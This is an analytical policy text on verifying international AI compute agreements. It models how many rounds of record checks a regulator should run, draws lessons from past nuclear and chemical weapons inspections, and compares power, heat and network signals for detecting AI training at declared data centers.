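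Chip production figures give a rough idea of how much hardware might be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, puts production at 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million can probably be traced too, leaving on the order of a million chips, or about 5 percent of production, unaccounted for. That is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which may be smaller because many of those chips may belong to small buyers with nothing to hide. According to the survey, a secret facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but inspectors couldn't rule one out with full confidence.

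Looking at different evidence lowers b. In the example, 6.8 percent of the developers with three clean rounds have an omission in the blind spot. A new kind of search with a 50 percent chance of detecting such an omission would find one at 3.4 percent of these developers, more than three times the rate for a fourth round of the old kind. Even with a 20 percent chance, it would do slightly better than the fourth round. Baker and colleagues suggest several other sources of evidence. Suppliers' documents can reveal a hidden data center because it needs many specialised components besides AI chips, and infrared images can help identify sites to inspect. Whistleblowers could be effective even if a developer split its work among relatively small clusters.

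A regulator could measure d by having one team delete known entries from a set of records and counting how many deletions a second team notices. The blind spot, b, is harder to measure because the regulator learns about it only when an omission the checks missed comes to light another way, such as through an informant. The regulator can then ask whether another round would ever have found the omission.

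### Weighing a find against the cost of looking

Another round of checks is worthwhile if the chance of finding something, multiplied by the value of a find, exceeds the cost of the round. Suppose a find is worth 80 times that cost. The first round then returns 5.6 times its cost on average, the second 3.0, the third 1.6 and the fourth 0.8, so the regulator should stop after three. It doesn't need to consider later rounds, because the chance of a find keeps falling and each would return even less than the fourth.

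If the value of a find halves with each round, the first three rounds return 5.6, 1.5 and 0.4, and the regulator should stop after the second.

The result also depends on the other inputs. With p at 5 percent, only the first round is worth doing, while with p at 50 percent the first five are. If the thoroughness of the check, d, is 80 percent, two rounds are worth doing. If d is 30 percent, four are, because each round leaves more for the next one to find. But if d is only 5 percent, even the first round isn't worth doing.

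Before starting another round, the regulator should also consider the monitoring that the same staff could do instead. Suppose a round takes three months, and three months of monitoring would have a 2.5 percent chance of catching a violation that is also worth 80. If both uses of the staff cost the same, the regulator should choose whichever is more likely to catch a violation. The second round is better than monitoring because its chance is 3.8 percent, but the third round's chance is only 2.0 percent. The regulator should therefore switch to monitoring after two rounds, even though a third would have covered its own expenses.

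Inspections can expose secrets as well as cost money. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, argues that every additional measure of assurance may reveal valuable information about the inspected party, such as how quickly a state can mobilise its computing. A fourth round of inspections may reveal as many secrets as the first while finding much less.

The figure of 80 can't be calculated, because it represents how much a government minds an undiscovered omission, and governments differ. The same article describes the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they didn't set either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government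 could accept. The model can't settle such a dispute, but each side can use it to see what its number implies.

### Growth in the world's chips

The case for stopping after two rounds relied on the value of a find halving with each round. For hidden chips, the usual argument is that the world's stock of computing power grows so fast that an old omission soon becomes a trivial share of it. If the stock doubles every 10 months, hidden chips that make up 1 percent of it today will make up 0.25 percent in 20 months.

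A 10-month doubling matches an older Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. An estimate covering all major chip designers, based on data from 2022 to 2025, was 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the latest figure, 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. At that rate, the hidden 1 percent would fall to 0.21 percent in 20 months.

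The new figure describes the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not the total stock. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the stock is probably still growing a little faster than sales. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page put annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, which is consistent with this. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, the hidden share would still be 0.46 percent after 20 months.

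A second consequence of this growth favours an early switch. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips sold after the switch will make up about 84 percent of it within two years. A regulator that tracks new chips well will therefore soon have a record of most of the world's computing power, however many older chips it missed. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracing chips already sold, because so few factories make the chips.

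Hidden chips keep their capacity even as their share of the world's AI computing power shrinks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into a number of H100s. A hidden 1 percent would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, in about a day and a half. They could still do so 20 months later, when their share would have fallen by three-quarters.

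The share matters if the regulator fears that a secret project will overtake the monitored ones, and in that case dilution is even faster than the chip figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a hidden cluster that could match today's largest training run could manage only about a fifteenth of the largest run 20 months from now. If the regulator instead fears a particular capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the hidden cluster's capacity matters, regardless of the size of everyone else's clusters.

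### Better algorithms for the same chips

Better training methods and data keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance, so a hidden cluster that is too small to train a dangerous model today may be large enough in a few years, even if no chips are added.

Nobody knows with much confidence how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability is falling. A common method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses, is to find the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and measure how fast the requirement fell. Few models qualify at each level, so the results are noisy. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho collected estimates for the main phase of training and found that their error bars ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

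The table applies the main estimates to an invented case. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. In this case, a model the regulator considers dangerous takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, 32 times as many. The last column gives the time until better methods close that gap.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the hidden cluster can train the model |
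|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 5.0 to 1.9 years |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 1.5 years |
| Ho's 80 percent interval | 2- to 50-fold | 5.0 years to 11 months |
| MIRI | About 60-fold | 10 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its range from a 2024 study. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. That estimate depends partly on subjective weights for different capability levels. Barnett quotes a range of 3- to 60-fold, but he cites earlier estimates, including Ho's, so his range is not independent support for them. Ho stresses how rough his own guess is. Developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. But the published estimates also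 don't fully capture improvements in post-training, the work done on a model after its main training.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a stronger reason to doubt that a hidden cluster would gain at these rates. It finds that much of the measured progress may come from growth in compute. By its extrapolation, most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help large runs more than small ones. Ho reports that in one of the paper's comparisons, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The owner of a fixed hidden stock can't keep scaling up, and so would miss part of the benefit.

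That doubt should not carry too much weight yet. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and Ho notes that the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude. He also thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, some of it written by stronger models, and a secret project could use such data too. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Models suitable for producing such outputs are easy to obtain, because those that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only four months, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

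The opposing effects don't cancel out, because they concern different dangers. The hidden cluster in the table takes five years to become dangerous if the yearly improvement is twofold, and 18 months if it is tenfold. Some of its chips may have failed after five years, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says only that AI hardware generally lasts for several years. A regulator that fears a fixed capability therefore has no good reason to halve the value it places on finding hidden chips with each round, and may have reason to raise it.

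Raising the value placed on a find does not justify repeating the same check endlessly. In the model, the chance of a find roughly halves with each clean round, so the value of a find would have to double between rounds for the next check to be as worthwhile as the last. Even then, the inspector would keep searching for omissions that this kind of check can find and would still miss the rest. It is better to spend the money on a different kind of search, and to do so soon. Barnett notes that if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

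### Objections to stopping

A developer that knows when the checks will end knows how long it has to keep a secret. In the example, an omission has about a 39 percent chance of going undetected through three rounds, and if the regulator has promised to stop there, no later check will find it. Barnett describes a related danger, that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips beforehand to hide some of their computing power.

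The regulator can partly answer this objection by not promising to stop checking. Suppose that after the third round, it has a one in five chance of holding another in each of the next five years. It would hold one extra round on average, and over the five years it would have a 41 percent chance of catching a findable omission that survived the first three rounds. A single round held immediately would have a 50 percent chance. The regulator accepts this lower chance of detection so that the developer has to keep its records consistent and its staff quiet for five more years without knowing whether anyone will look. Random rounds don't help with omissions in the blind spot. To detect stockpiling, the regulator needs sales records from before the announcement, because chips bought in a hurry will be missing from an inventory that begins on the day monitoring starts.

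Old models are also a problem because developers can train them further. Erben and colleagues note that a developer expanding an existing model can reuse its design and may need fewer trial runs, so it takes less time to go from decision to finished product. The additional training can matter a great deal. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Monitoring would still miss the compute already used to train the starting model.

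The regulator can address this problem without searching the past by requiring a documented history for every model that a developer trains further on monitored chips. If the history is missing, the regulator can assume that the developer used as much compute as it plausibly could have. A developer would then gain little by bringing an undeclared model to a declared site. It could still train the model on hidden chips, but in that case the regulator should look for the undeclared chips rather than the model.

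Finding an old model also achieves less than finding old chips. An inspector who finds a cluster can put meters on it, whereas a developer can be ordered to delete a model, but Barnett argues that it could be infeasible to verify that every copy is gone. The largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a few. Finding an ordinary model may not prevent much harm, since comparable models will probably be free to download within months. But finding an exceptionally dangerous one is valuable even years later, because the regulator then knows that it has to watch how people use small clusters as well as large ones.

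The last objection is that a check can be useful even when it finds nothing, because developers who expect to be checked are more likely to tell the truth. The stopping rule above does not count this benefit, and even a small effect would change the answer. The fourth round returned 0.8 times its cost, a shortfall of 0.2. It would break even if it also lowered the chance of some future omission, again worth 80, by a quarter of a percentage point.

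Regulators have too little experience with compute declarations to say whether the effect is that large. But deterrence depends on what a developer expects to happen to its next declaration, and a fourth check of the 2024 records does little to change that. It may weaken deterrence if it keeps staff too busy to check the 2027 records. Monitoring also deters, so the regulator should count only the deterrence that another round would add to it. That addition is likely to be small at declared sites, which have meters, and larger for undeclared clusters, which only a continuing search can find.

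How much each argument matters depends on the kind of omission:

| Argument for more checking | Hidden chips and sites | Undeclared models | Misreported or undeclared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms add to the danger | Strong: the same chips can train more capable models | Moderate: better post-training can improve old weights | None: the run is over |
| A known end date rewards concealment | Strong: chips bought before the date keep working | Moderate: copies made before the date remain usable | Weak, though a developer might rush a run through first |
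| Old weights can be trained further | Only if the hidden chips do the training | Strong, unless the regulator demands a history for each model | Moderate: an understated run lowers the cumulative total |
| Clean checks deter | Strong: meters don't reach undeclared sites | Moderate | Weak once monitoring covers new runs |

A regulator can reflect these differences by valuing each kind of discovery separately. Suppose it values finding hidden chips at 160 times the cost of a round, an undeclared model at 40 times and a misreported run at 20 times. If p, d and b are the same for all three, it should do four rounds for chips, two for models and one for runs. At least one of the four chip rounds should use evidence that the others do not, because the chance of finding hidden chips falls to 1 percent by the fourth identical round.

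## What nuclear and chemical inspectors did when past accounts could not be closed

Since the early 1990s, weapons inspectors have faced the same choice between checking past declarations and monitoring current activity. South Africa, North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria each gave them an account of the past that was incomplete or that they could not confirm. These cases show what happened to the doubts once monitoring had begun, but because they are famous disputes, they can't show how often an ordinary declaration is complete.

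### How much material matters, and how fast

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has quantified what counts as a material omission. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb. The timeliness goal is the longest inspectors should take to notice that a significant quantity has gone missing. It roughly corresponds to the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

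| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more.

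Inspectors use the two numbers to decide which discrepancies to pursue and how often to visit. They need to check a store of separated plutonium every month, but a store of low-enriched uranium only once a year. A compute regulator would need equivalents of both numbers.

### South Africa: open records and a missing story

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that October. Regular inspections began in November, while a separate team checked whether the inventory was complete.

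The team had unusually good evidence. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), plants had to keep records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s. The team used them to calculate a material balance, which compares the uranium-235 that entered an enrichment plant with the amount that left in the product and waste or remained inside. The two amounts should be equal, but at the pilot plant, which had made highly enriched uranium, they weren't. Poor measurement could explain the difference, because the managers had put little value on the leftover depleted uranium and had no formal programme for measuring it. Electricity use, operating logs and product registers all agreed with the declared production. In September 1992 the agency reported finding no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

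Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had completed six and left a seventh unfinished. The inspectors had already visited the Vastrap range in the Kalahari Desert, where they took samples and described a corrugated metal building. Their report does not mention the two shafts that South Africa had dug there for nuclear tests.

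South Africa's inventory proved accurate. The country had melted down the bomb uranium and returned it to the civilian stock before its agreement with the IAEA took effect, so inspectors could count the material. But an accurate list of what the country owned in 1991 did not show what it had done with the material in the 1980s.

The team then examined thousands of past operating records and estimated how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made, as the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes. The estimate was consistent with the declaration, and the discrepancy in the balance shrank to a size that ordinary measurement errors could explain. Other gaps remained. The government had finished destroying documents from the weapons programme the day before the announcement, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental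 devices.

A discrepancy also remained at a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium. The agency gave it lower priority and planned to investigate it during regular inspections as far as possible. That was sensible because low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb. South Africa had also given inspectors a standing invitation to visit any site connected with the old programme.

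Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's representative on the IAEA's Board of Governors, said in 2011 that the agency had needed nearly 18 years to reach its final conclusion that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use (*Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*). He was urging patience over Iran. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the agency draws that conclusion only for states that accept an additional protocol with wider inspection rights, which South Africa did not do until 2002. This explains part of the delay.

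### North Korea: evidence that could not be recovered

North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the radioactive waste. The isotope mix in both depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one operation should match.

The head of the IAEA (1993) told the UN Security Council that North Korea's plutonium and waste did not match, like two gloves from different pairs. Each implied something that the country had not declared. The analysis suggested several operations but could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so the omission might have been trivial or enough for a bomb.

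The waste gave inspectors another lead. Separating a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. Satellite images showed a building whose lower floor was hidden by landscaping, and an apparent waste site covered with earth and planted with trees. North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the board found it in non-compliance on 1 April.

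The fuel still inside the reactor offered better evidence. North Korea said it was the original load, and inspectors could have tested this by measuring selected rods. If the operators had removed earlier fuel, they could have extracted plutonium from it. The IAEA explained in February 1993 which rods it would need to set aside. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without those arrangements, and within weeks inspectors could no longer carry out the test. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the result "irreversible".

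Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities, and inspectors stayed at the site for eight years to verify the freeze, although the 1992 declaration remained unverified throughout. In October 2002 the United States reported that North Korea had acknowledged a secret uranium enrichment programme, which the freeze did not cover. That December, North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras, including those at a pond with more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and told the inspectors to leave. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) concludes that the agency could no longer verify that no material had been diverted.

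Inspectors use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that saves them from measuring everything again. They measure an item once, seal it and keep a camera on it. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, the old measurement still holds. If either fails, they need other evidence. During 1993 and early 1994, cameras at North Korea's plutonium plant stopped working for periods, and inspectors later found broken seals. They took samples and mapped radiation around the equipment, and early results showed no sign that anyone had processed recently irradiated fuel. They could check for this despite the gaps because processing fuel leaves radioactive traces.

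### Iraq: monitoring beside an unfinished account

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled everything except the nuclear work, which went to the IAEA. Resolution 715 of October 1991 approved plans for ongoing monitoring to stop Iraq from rebuilding these weapons with equipment that also had civilian uses. UNSCOM had to report on this monitoring every six months, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) explains.

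The commission shifted its effort to monitoring before it had a complete account of Iraq's past programmes. In June 1994 it reported that its work now concentrated essentially on monitoring (United Nations, 1994). A year later it was satisfied it had a good overall picture of the chemical and missile programmes. It saw no pattern of concealment in the remaining uncertainties and expected monitoring to detect any attempt to rebuild. Iraq's biological account was still not credible. Iraq wanted the chemical, missile and nuclear files closed first, and offered to address the biological file if it considered its prospects favourable, according to a June report (United Nations, 1995).

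In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its third "full, final and complete" biological declaration and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* also lists new disclosures about missiles, the nerve agent VX and nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials led inspectors to a farm that, the IAEA reported, held more than a hundred trunks and boxes of documents and other material. The agency also learned of a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Iraq had not diverted any of the material, because bombing had damaged the installations it needed.

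The commission told the United Nations (1995) that without Iraq's admissions, settling the same questions would have taken long periods of inspection and inquiries into purchases abroad. Persistent checking had already discredited Iraq's cover story before the defection exposed much more of the programme. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* notes that early in 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with irrefutable evidence of biological weapons work.

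Iraq's cooperation collapsed in 1998, and the Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim what to do next. Inter Press Service reported that the panel found most of the banned weapons were gone, but VX and biological toxins remained unaccounted for. The panel did not try to rank the open questions. Amorim told the United Nations (1999) that it would have been very difficult to agree on which questions remained and how much each mattered.

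The UN panel on Iraq proposed investigating the unresolved issues within a stronger monitoring system, which would be "if anything, more intrusive" than the old one, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council agreed in December 1999 by 11 votes to none, with four abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) says the new commission was to run the monitoring, address the unresolved issues and identify more sites to watch. Iraq did not admit the commission's inspectors until November 2002, and they left the following March, just before the US-led invasion.

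The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Because Iraq had done so without inspectors present and with poor records, it could not later prove what it had destroyed. Some of the gaps that inspectors had pursued for a decade concerned weapons that no longer existed. A developer's missing logs, likewise, may not mean that it is still hiding something.

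### Iran: a closed file and lost cameras

By 2011 the IAEA could confirm that Iran had not diverted its declared material, but could not give credible assurance that nothing undeclared existed. It was also investigating allegations of past weapons work that were based partly on information from other governments. Minty complained that some key allegations came from only one or two governments.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers set a timetable for ending that inquiry. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that, before the end of 2003, Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb. Some activities continued after 2003, but the IAEA found no credible signs of any after 2009. The IAEA's board closed the matter two weeks later, although parts of the history were still unclear. In January 2016, monitoring under the deal expanded to cover more of the supply chain,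 including centrifuge production.

In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, and inspectors later found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The board had closed an agenda item, but the IAEA could still ask about undeclared material because its safeguards agreement with Iran remained in force.

The monitoring did not last as well. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring measures and withheld the camera recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. The IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges. New cameras could not show how many Iran had made in the meantime.

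Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors lost access to the enriched uranium there. In November the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about those stocks too, and had not verified them for five months. Its last estimate before the attacks included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, that amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Five months without verification was already five times the timeliness goal for such material.

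### Syria: a gap that was real

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the removal and destruction of that stock, and in 2014 sent a team to resolve gaps in the declaration. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, but the OPCW never accepted it as accurate and complete. From 2017, inspectors returned to Syria's main military research centre, usually twice a year rather than continuously.

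Meanwhile, OPCW investigators attributed several further chemical attacks to Syrian government forces. So the gaps in Syria's account could not all be missing records of items destroyed long before, as many of Iraq's were. From the outside the two accounts looked similar, because in both cases the declaration kept changing, there were too few documents and inspectors did not trust the government.

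Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the OPCW to inspect previously closed sites. The organisation believed that more than a hundred locations might be connected to the old chemical weapons programme, several times the number Assad had declared. At the start of 2026, over 12 years after the first version, the declaration was still incomplete, but the new government was willing to help inspectors complete it.

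### What the cases support about switching

Inspectors began monitoring current activity before they had finished checking past accounts. South Africa's regular inspections started within weeks of its declaration, and Iraq's monitoring overlapped with years of argument about old weapons. Over time, inspectors changed how they divided their effort between past and current activity, and how much priority they gave each old question. These cases support starting monitoring early. They provide little evidence about what would happen if a regulator stopped examining the past altogether, because the inspectors kept a legal basis for returning to it.

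Many of the most revealing discoveries came from events outside inspectors' control, such as de Klerk's announcement, Hussein Kamel's defection and the fall of Assad. This fits the earlier stopping model, in which repeated checks of the same kind find less and less. North Korea is a counterexample, since ordinary sampling exposed its false history within months. Inspectors had a new kind of evidence there, and the first round of checks revealed a great deal.

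In North Korea, inspectors could have postponed an interview or a search of import records, but they lost a central part of the reactor's history once the fuel rods were removed without proper controls. A regulator moving to continuous monitoring should first secure any evidence about past AI compute and training that could be lost in the same way, even if it has no time to analyse it yet.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

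Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because each accelerator is a single object with a serial number, while uranium comes as gas, powder and liquid and can stick to the inside of pipes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA tools and looks for AI equivalents. One equivalent is an itemised inventory of a data center, including its chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list. That is a serious obstacle for a treaty, but a legislature could give a national regulator this power.

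Past chip use is much harder to reconstruct than past uranium enrichment. Uranium-235 doesn't vanish when it passes through an enrichment plant, so inspectors can compare what went in with what came out. They have no similar check for computing. A chip that trained a secret model in March looks the same in April as one that stood idle. Training uses electricity and gives off heat at the time, but it leaves nothing like plutonium waste for an inspector to sample later.

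A gap in monitoring does more damage at a data center than at a nuclear plant. In North Korea, inspectors could still sample a plant after the cameras failed. Data center inspectors could recount the chips to restore the inventory, but no measurement of the chips would show what they had computed during the gap. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a three-day gap would be long enough to hide a training run above the EU threshold.

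The comparison with nuclear material fails for model weights. Taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the inventory shows no loss. Inspectors could confirm that South Africa had returned all its bomb uranium, but they can't confirm that a developer has handed over every copy of a model.

These differences strengthen the case for monitoring computing as it happens, and arms control researchers Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari reach a similar conclusion from treaty history in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. They analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that permanent inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. These data show what treaty negotiators chose, which is weaker evidence than a record of what caught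 violators. For an AI treaty, the paper proposes relying mainly on continuous monitoring and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments can be reluctant to accuse a country with powerful allies.

The same researchers see other limits to the analogy. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge what the trained model can do. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, much faster than chemical weapons do. The researchers also expect staffing to be difficult, because they put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

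### More assurance, more exposed secrets

Evidence that helps inspectors check a past account can also be dangerous to keep. In South Africa, the IAEA team recommended destroying drawings, photographs and components that revealed how the weapons worked. It wanted the remaining archive kept for three months in case questions arose, and then destroyed too. This lowered the risk that someone would copy the design, but left less for later inspectors to check. A compute regulator that stores a developer's code and checkpoints would face a similar choice.

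The War on the Rocks article draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why such conflicts can prevent agreements. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a factory full of commercial secrets to find out which. AI data centers fall in between because they are large and use a lot of power, but legal research, commercial products and military work can run on the same chips.

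Continuous monitoring can expose information beyond violations, a problem that a single audit largely avoids. According to the article, a series of seemingly harmless totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images or hiring records, the data might reveal when a new model is due. Better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also help them infer this other information, including from data collected years earlier. Domestic opponents of an agreement could then cite any remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

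Continuous monitoring isn't always more intrusive than checking past declarations. A total from a power meter may expose less than repeating a training run, which requires giving an inspector the developer's code and data. How much monitoring exposes depends on how detailed the signal is, how long the regulator keeps it and who can combine it with other information.

To remedy this, the article proposes "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from all other information and let the inspected party check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It says nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports similar uncertainty about building verification into AI hardware for use between states. The most optimistic experts expect production at scale to take two years and tens of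 millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

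## Power, heat and activity signals from declared data centers

A regulator that monitors a declared data center needs signals that change with what the chips are doing. Some come from sensors that the regulator can own, such as power meters and cameras. Others come from on-chip counters read by the operator's software. Ideally, the signals would show whether a chip is training a model, running inference or standing idle, and reveal nothing about the model itself.

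### Why training looks different

Training consists of repeated steps in which the chips run a batch of data through the model, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, exchange their results and update the parameters. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they wait for one another. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements that put this drop at about 30 percent. The cycle repeats roughly once a second, and all the chips in a run follow it together, so it shows up in the whole building's power draw.

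During inference, a chip first processes the user's prompt in a short burst of intense calculation (prefill). It then generates the answer one token at a time (decode), spending much of that time fetching data from memory. Serving software keeps adding and removing requests, so the chips' activity follows no shared pattern, and idle chips draw little power.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the parameter update, a step in training but not in inference, also causes a brief, deep dip in a chip's power, probably because the chip is waiting for its memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, because inference skips the backward calculation.

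Network traffic differs for a similar reason. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips answering separate batches of requests have little to tell each other, whereas chips training copies of the same model must share their updates. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) describes the resulting traffic as a regular on-off pattern whose volume depends on the model. In the simplest arrangement, where d chips each hold a full copy of a model with N parameters stored in b bytes each, the volume per step is

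N × b × 2(d − 1) ÷ d

For a model with 7 billion parameters, 2 bytes per parameter and 64 copies, the formula gives about 28 gigabytes. Anyone who knows the volume can use the same formula to estimate the model's size, so even a byte count exposes commercially sensitive information.

To detect training from network traffic, a regulator has to measure the backend network, which connects the accelerators during training. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes this from the frontend network, which carries datasets, checkpoints and logs. A counter on the frontend would miss the updates that accelerators exchange. According to *MonkeyTree* (2026), the heaviest training traffic stays inside the server, but the exchange of updates dominates the traffic that leaves it. This exchange was 7.5 times as large as the traffic between successive parts of the model for Llama, and 29.4 times as large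 for GPT. Scher and Thiergart warn that new methods of distributed training may make this signal ineffective.

### What each sensor can show

| Signal | What it can show | Reading frequency | Who controls the sensor | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a building or rack | Whether a large synchronized job is running, and a loose limit on total computing | At least twice a second to follow training steps | The regulator, if it owns and seals the meter | When a developer trains and for how long |
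| Current into one chip | Whether that chip is training, serving users or idle | 200,000 to 10 million times a second in experiments | The regulator, with access to each server | Possibly details of the model's design |
| Heat | Whether chips are active, and roughly how hard they work | Once a second for a chip's own thermometer | The operator for the thermometer, the regulator for an outside camera | Activity levels and the layout of the hall |
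| Volume and timing of network traffic | Whether chips are exchanging training updates | Several times per training step | The operator for network equipment, the regulator for a separate device | Approximate model size and how the job is divided |
| On-chip activity counters | Whether a chip is training, if the readings are genuine | Once a second | The operator's software | Patterns of use, but no code, data or weights |
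| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone has moved a chip or touched a sensor | Continuously for cameras, at inspections for seals | The regulator | Equipment, layout and staff movements |

Heat adds the least information because it mostly repeats the power signal. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, so temperature follows power, but slowly, which blurs the one-second rhythm. A thermal camera could still help confirm that a hall declared idle is idle. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) mentions thermal cameras, microphones and antennas as possible sensors but leaves testing them to future work.

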